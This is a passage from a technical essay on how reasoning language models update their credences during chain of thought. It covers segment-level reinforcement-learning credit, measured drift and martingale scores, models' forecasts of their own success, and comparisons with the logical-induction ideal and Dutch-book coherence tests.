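Reinforcement learning could also cause models to lose answers they have already found. Under GRPO, every token in a trace gets the same credit or blame. If a model reaches the right answer after 2,000 tokens but abandons it by token 5,000, training discourages the first 2,000 tokens as much as the rest.

Lee, Dai and colleagues therefore divide each trace at the points where the model states an answer. Suppose the right answer is 18 and a trace states 12, 18, 18 and 12. The text between the first 12 and the first 18 gets positive credit. The text leading to the second 18 gets somewhat less, so that the model doesn't learn to confirm the same answer endlessly. The text between the second 18 and the final 12 gets a penalty that grows the longer the model continues. The whole trace also scores higher than one that never found the answer. Removing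 this partial credit lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 54.6%, the largest effect among the components they removed.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, Nemotron-4B, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition-level problems:

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 55.65% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 56.95% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short correct traces | 56.88% | 45.9% |
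| GRPO with credit by segment | 57.48% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with credit by segment | 59.45% | 47.5% |

The gains are small, and on AIME 2025 the method did worse than Dr. GRPO alone. A 14-billion-parameter model gained more, 4.1 points over GRPO. This model became better at recovering from wrong intermediate answers, although penalizing changes of answer could have made it less likely to correct them. Its correct traces contained about twice as many resolved contradictions as those of the model trained with ordinary GRPO (0.92 per trace against 0.47).

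Lee and colleagues use the phrase "answer drift" for a trace that reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one. This describes a change of answer, not a measured change in credence. Such training could still reduce credence drift by making high confidence justified. By the 1 − f/2 bound, a model with an average credence of 0.95 in its early answers is incoherent if it abandons 15% of them but can be coherent if it abandons only 8%.

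### Predictable updates without reasoning training

He and colleagues found positive slopes in nearly all of their chain-of-thought tests of models without reasoning training, so reasoning training can't be the only cause of entrenchment. But these models had been fine-tuned for conversation, which usually includes some reinforcement learning, so the tests don't isolate the effect of generating text.

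DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 are the closest to a matched pair, because both were trained from the same base model. Without a system prompt, R1 had the lower Martingale Score in all three domains. The last column gives the number of reasoning steps R1 would need for each V3 step to become equally entrenched, assuming the slope compounds from step to step.

| Domain | V3 | R1 | R1 steps per V3 step for equal entrenchment |
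|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.034 | 0.021 | 1.6 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.116 | 0.050 | 2.2 |
| ICLR reviews | 0.103 | 0.068 | 1.5 |

R1 also had lower scores in all three domains when the prompt told the models to doubt themselves. In He and colleagues' regression over all their experiments, only R1 differed clearly from the rest, and its updates were more likely to move toward the truth. If reinforcement learning for reasoning caused entrenchment, R1 should have scored higher than V3.

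The comparison has several weaknesses. The scores are per step, and He and colleagues counted a new step at every blank line. Reasoning models tend to write at length, so R1 could easily have written twice as many steps as V3, which would erase most or all of the difference over a whole trace. The credences also come from GPT-4o, which may have judged R1's text more balanced even if R1's own credences were no steadier. Besides the reward, R1's training differed from V3's by including supervised reasoning examples. When the models debated copies of themselves, neither had consistently lower scores. R1's slopes were still positive and statistically significant under all nine combinations of domain and prompt with chain of thought. He and colleagues write that they have not systematically studied reasoning trained by reinforcement learning.

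Other work suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that a base model can often match its trained version if it gets enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem before training, the model had solved every one at least once, though its success rate on a single attempt was only 23.5%. If base models also update predictably, reinforcement learning could make this more or less common without having created it.

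### The missing experiment

None of these training studies tracked a model's credence in fixed claims along its traces during training. An experiment that did would need one model, saved at regular intervals during reinforcement learning, and one set of claims with known answers, about half of them false. At each checkpoint, the experimenter would measure the model's credence in every claim before the trace, at several points along it, and at the end. The experimenter could then calculate the regression slope, the average change in credence, and the Brier score at the start and end of the trace.

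If the reward causes drift, the slope should be near zero at the first checkpoint and move away from zero as training proceeds. If text generation causes it, the slope should be present from the start and change little. If training affects only length, the slope per step should stay the same while total drift grows with the number of steps, so the experimenter should report drift over the whole trace as well as per step. A parallel run with a Brier reward on the final confidence would show whether improving that confidence also reduces the drift leading up to it.

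Methods for reading a model's credences can become less accurate as training changes the model. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) fitted methods that estimate confidence from a model's traces on a base model, then applied them after reinforcement learning. Three of them lost 24% to 34% of their score for separating right answers from wrong ones, and one of these fell from 0.745 to 0.491, which is no better than chance. An experimenter who trained a probe once and used it at every checkpoint could therefore mistake the probe's loss of accuracy for a change in the model's credences. To avoid this, they would have to refit the probe at each checkpoint.

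Noise in the readings could also change during training and alter the slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* offers a correction that needs no repeated readings. It uses the reading from one step earlier, pₜ₋₁, to estimate the slope as

cov(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, pₜ₋₁) / cov(pₜ, pₜ₋₁),

where cov is the covariance across claims. Random error in pₜ is unrelated to pₜ₋₁, so on average it drops out of both covariances.

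Swapping traces between checkpoints would then show whether drift comes from what the model writes or from how it reads. The early checkpoint would give its credences while reading the late checkpoint's traces, and vice versa. If credences drift whenever the late checkpoint wrote the trace, training has changed the writing, perhaps by making it more one-sided. If they drift whenever the late checkpoint reads the trace, training has changed how the model responds to the text.

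If detecting a slope of 0.037 takes 730 claims, then under the same assumptions, detecting a difference of that size between the slopes at two checkpoints takes about 1,460 claims at each checkpoint. Using the same claims at every checkpoint should reduce that number. Small open models would make the experiment practical, since the runs in these studies used models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and often only a few hundred training steps.

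## How measured behaviour compares with logical induction

Logical induction gives three standards for judging a reasoning model. A logical inductor's credences settle, it expects no net change in them, and it trusts its later credences. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain that they designed logical inductors to meet only two requirements: a program must be able to compute the credences, and no efficient trader may exploit them. The three properties follow from these requirements. No comparable requirement guarantees that the properties occur together in a language model, so a model could have one without the others, and each needs its own test.

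| Property of a logical inductor | Counterpart in a reasoning model | Measurements so far |
|---|---|---|
| Its credence in each claim converges | Credence stops moving as the trace grows, and stops near the truth | Many studies of when answers stop changing, few of credences |
| Its credence matches the credence it expects to have later | No predictable drift, and no gap between its present view and its own forecast of its later view | Several tests of drift, one near-test of the forecast |
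| It trusts its later credences | Accurate forecasts of its later success, and deference to its longer reasoning | Several tests of forecasts, no direct test of deference |

### Settling on an answer and settling on the truth

Models' credences settle, often long before the models stop writing. Where they settle is more informative than whether they do, because every finite trace has a last credence. A logical inductor's credence in a claim that its axioms decide converges to the truth. A model that did the same would approach 100% accuracy on mathematics with enough thought, but R1-32B's accuracy on AIME levelled off at about 55% after 12,000 tokens.

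An inductor's credence in each sentence also has only one limit, whereas a model that samples its words can settle on different answers in different runs. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the limit as uncertain and call its probability distribution, given the original prompt, the martingale posterior. If the credences form a martingale, the average of this distribution equals the starting credence. For example, a model whose runs settle at 0.9 half the time and at 0.5 otherwise should have started at 0.7.

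Rapid settling isn't a good sign in itself. In the experiment by Welch and colleagues, the model that became almost certain once it could see its own earlier answers was right on only about 70% of the test set.

### A model's forecast of its own later view

The second property has two parts. One is that credences don't drift predictably. The regression tests examine this, subject to the doubts already described about whose credences they measure. The other part is that the reasoner's present credence matches its own forecast of its later credence. Testing this requires asking the model for its current credence and for the credence it expects to have after reasoning.

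In the nearest experiment, from *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and averaged the probabilities for the actions over ten runs with a chain of thought. They then asked each model, without any reasoning, for its immediate choice and, separately, for a prediction of the choice it would make after reasoning. For GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate choice was.

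If the immediate choice expresses the model's present view, this breaks the rule by the model's own predictions, because its present view leaves out a change it could predict. Suppose it gives an action a probability of 0.9 immediately but predicts that it will give 0.7 after reasoning. A trader could sell a share in that action for 90 cents and buy, for 70 cents, a contract that pays the share's later price. The contract covers the cost of buying the share back, so the trader keeps 20 cents whatever that price is.

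The comparison calls for caution because a dilemma has no answer key, so the probability of choosing an action isn't a credence in a fact. The measure of closeness, Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is closer), also heavily penalises near-certainty. If the reasoned probability is 0.8, an immediate answer of 0.99 scores 0.43 and a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.19, even though 0.99 is nearer to 0.8 and 0.5 favours neither action. A model could therefore appear to foresee its later choices just by hedging its predictions.

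The wording of the prompt may also affect the answer. In Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more evenly over the text, which accounted for 23.9% of the shift in its answer. They conjecture that this leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, the request improved its immediate judgment and may not have elicited a forecast. The two immediate answers would still be inconsistent with each other.

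### Drift tests as trading strategies

The general martingale condition requires w × (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) to average zero. If w is the number of shares a trader holds, negative for shares sold short, this product is the trader's profit. Each choice of w is therefore a trading strategy, and testing the condition with that w measures the strategy's average profit.

The regression in He and colleagues corresponds to a trader that buys claims with high credences and sells claims with low ones. Suppose it holds 100 × (p − 0.5) shares of each claim, and that the slope is 0.103, the average for r/ChangeMyView, with a neutral point of 0.5. One round on two claims goes like this:

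- The first claim has a credence of 0.80, so the trader buys 30 shares at 80 cents. After a reasoning step, the expected price is 83.1 cents, for an expected profit of 93 cents.
- The second claim has a credence of 0.30, so the trader sells 20 shares at 30 cents. The expected price falls to 27.9 cents, for an expected profit of 41 cents.

The expected total profit is $1.34. The trader closes both positions at the later prices, so nobody needs to find out whether either claim is true. But if surprises typically move each credence by 0.1, the profit from one round has a standard deviation of about $3.60, and the trader loses money in more than a third of rounds. Over 100 independent rounds, the expected profit is $134, with a standard deviation of $36. The trader would also be betting against the judge, GPT-4o, rather than the reasoning model.

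A simpler rule, based on trace length, is to buy the answer the model favours at the start and sell when the trace ends. With a drift of 0.005 per step and traces that average 40 steps, the trader makes 20 cents a share on average. The trader must buy before knowing which answer will win, and must count every trace, including short ones.

Augenblick and Rabin's movement test amounts to holding 1 − 2p shares at credence p, which is a bet that credences will move toward 0.5. Against the reasoner that starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.9 three times in four, this trader sells a fifth of a share and loses 3 cents on average. That loss equals the gap between the reasoner's movement of 0.09 and its fall in uncertainty of 0.12. A reliable loss is as informative as a reliable profit, because the opposite strategy would make money.

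### Forecasting one's own success

An inductor that trusts its later credences must have sensible expectations about them. In a language model, the easiest such expectation to test is its prediction of how often it will succeed. According to Naphade and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can estimate whether their own outputs are correct. More recent studies ask the model for its estimate before it starts work.

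*Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, asked each model for its chance of solving a task from the description alone and reports that every model was overconfident. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, success rates fell by more than predictions did, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. If a bettor sold each model a ticket that paid a dollar when the model succeeded, at a price equal to its predicted chance of success, the bettor would make an average of 13 cents a task from GLM-5.2 and 38 cents from Qwen3.5-9B on the easier benchmark.

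These losses show that the forecasts are badly calibrated, but finding drift would take a second reading after the task.

A reasoning model can solve a problem in its hidden chain of thought before it states even its first forecast, and that forecast then already contains the later view it should predict. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) switched off reasoning for this reason when it asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success.

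Other researchers extract forecasts from a model's activations without asking the model. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes can predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether the final answer will be right, even among problems of similar difficulty. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on network for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At any point in a trace, the network predicts the chance of a correct answer after up to 8,192 more tokens, in steps of 512. Its forecasts improve as the trace grows.

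This lets a program decide whether the model should keep thinking. If ψ is the forecast chance of a right answer after more thinking and R is the estimated value of the best answer so far, the model should continue when the expected gain, ψ × (1 − R), exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens. With ψ at 0.4 and a penalty of 0.05, the model should continue at R = 0.5, where the gain is 0.2, and stop at R = 0.9, where it is 0.04. The formula assumes that the model can recognize the better answer and keep it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this rule cut computation by 26% on average compared with fixed cutoffs, at the same accuracy. The network is sometimes overconfident, though, and the model then keeps sampling without benefit.

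The network's forecasts can be tested for drift without an answer key. Its forecast for 2,048 more tokens should equal the average of its forecasts for the remaining 1,536 tokens, taken after many different 512-token continuations. A difference would show that the network's forecasts drift, but would not by itself show whether the model's credences do.

Accurate self-forecasts also don't prove that a model has special knowledge of itself, since it might be predicting what any similar model would do. Naphade and colleagues had models predict one another and found that models were on average better at predicting themselves (p = 0.021). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found contrary evidence. It compared questions about a model's own behaviour with questions about AI assistants in general, in situations such as a user insisting that a right answer is wrong. When models saw the specific test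 items, the other models' combined answers predicted each model's behaviour at least as well as its own answer did.

The results may differ because the first study covers tasks such as guessing one's own next few words, while the second covers habits that models share. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to change an input just enough to alter their own decision. Telling them to imagine seeing the changed input for the first time and predict their response made little difference overall, and the study reports anecdotally that these predictions were often wrong.

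### Deferring to longer thought

Self-trust also requires a reasoner to defer to its later credences. A literature search found no experiment that gives a model the credence it reached after longer reasoning and checks whether the model adopts it. The closest experiments show models their own earlier answers.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to choose again after receiving advice from a supposed second model. The model changed its mind in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it could see that answer. Seeing its first answer also made the model more confident in that answer. The model learns nothing new about the city from seeing its own answer, so this rise is predictable drift. The effect disappeared when the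 researchers attributed the answer to another model.

A model's own words can also affect its answers to unrelated questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measured how much this shifted its answer to a different question. Changing the models' internal processing removed at least 86% of this effect, while 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their standalone answers. The pull toward earlier answers therefore seems largely separate from the ability to answer.

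When a model sees a full chain of thought, it matters less whether the model wrote it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge whether answers were correct, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. Visible reasoning swayed a model in much the same way whether it was judging its own answer straight after writing it or acting as an outside judge. A model that defers to any long argument would satisfy the self-trust inequality when the argument is right, but would be misled when it is wrong.

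A direct test of deference could distinguish three responses. Suppose a model immediately gives a claim a credence of 0.8, and an experimenter tells it in a new conversation that it gave the claim 0.3 after 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If it ignores this, it stays at 0.8. If it treats its later self as an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time and thinks the claim false, Bayes' theorem takes the odds from 4:1 to 12:7, a credence of 0.63. If it trusts its later self, it should move to 0.3, because the later view already takes the first impression into account and averaging the two would count that impression twice.

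A model should defer fully to its longer reasoning only if that reasoning is reliable enough to warrant it. On *CaveBench*, higher effort raised Sol's score on questions about a driven pendulum from four out of ten to ten out of ten, but lowered its score on questions about stress patterns in a loaded material from seven to five. The drop could easily be chance. If such differences hold up, a model should trust its longer reasoning more on some kinds of question than on others. The conditional form of the no-net-update theorem requires an inductor to learn such distinctions when an efficient program can identify them.

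### Where the comparison fails

A logical inductor corrects itself as its deductive process settles more sentences. But a language model's weights stay fixed between traces, so a bias in how it updates will be the same on the millionth claim as on the first, except for what it can learn within one conversation. The model also has no internal counterpart to the combined trader, whose orders the inductor must balance before it sets each day's prices. The closest equivalent is training with a penalty on predictable change, such as Kim and colleagues' loss, but the penalty no longer applies once training ends.

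The time scales don't match either. The theorems compare day n with some later day as n grows without bound, while a trace is one deliberation of a few thousand tokens on one question. A trace has no natural counterpart among an inductor's days, and an inductor may be arbitrarily wrong on any finite number of them. A trace with drifting credences could therefore come from an inductor that hasn't learned much yet.

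Fixed weights partly answer this last objection, because they prevent a model from correcting its behaviour later, as an inductor might. If the model's true slope on an endless supply of similar claims were 0.103, the trader above could keep betting small amounts, and its profit would almost certainly grow without limit after finite early losses. The remaining uncertainty is statistical, since an experimenter can only estimate the slope from a finite sample.

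Finally, an inductor's price is its credence by definition, while a model's stated number may not accurately reflect anything inside the model. If a model's credence stayed at 0.6 but its stated numbers varied randomly around it, a trader could profit by buying below 0.6 and selling above it. That profit would prove that the stated numbers were incoherent, but not that the underlying credence had moved. Someone who relied only on the stated numbers would lose the same amount whether or not it had.

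### Measuring distance from the ideal

A logical inductor's properties can serve as a target even if no language model can be one. Garrabrant and colleagues argue in the 2017 paper that designers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate practical approximations to ideal algorithms known to behave well. Researchers already measure how far probabilities stated at one time are from an ideal. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores a forecaster by the profit a bettor could guarantee from its inconsistent answers.

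*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies the idea to forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the range that combined them. The two parts should add up to the whole but fall short by about 0.033. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each part and sells a third of a share in the whole gains 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar of total stake, equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one probability.

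Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Profit can therefore distinguish models with similar accuracy, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Asking about more events can never reduce the measured profit, so each figure is a lower bound on incoherence over a larger set of questions. Measured drift is also a lower bound, because adding traders can never reduce the best trader's profit.

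In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues measured updating by eliciting prior probabilities, the strength of the evidence and revised probabilities in separate conversations. Among models trained only to predict text, larger ones came closer to Bayes' theorem. Because the measure is a correlation, a model whose updates were always half the right size could score perfectly, even though its credences would drift as it received the evidence in stages.

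A distance that counts only drift would miss a model that gives every claim a credence of 1 and never revises it. Logical induction excludes such a model because its traders can also hold their shares until the deductive process settles the claims, so they would profit by betting against the false ones. Where there is an answer key, a test of a real model can check for both problems by running one trader that sells at the model's later price and another that holds its shares until the key settles the claim.
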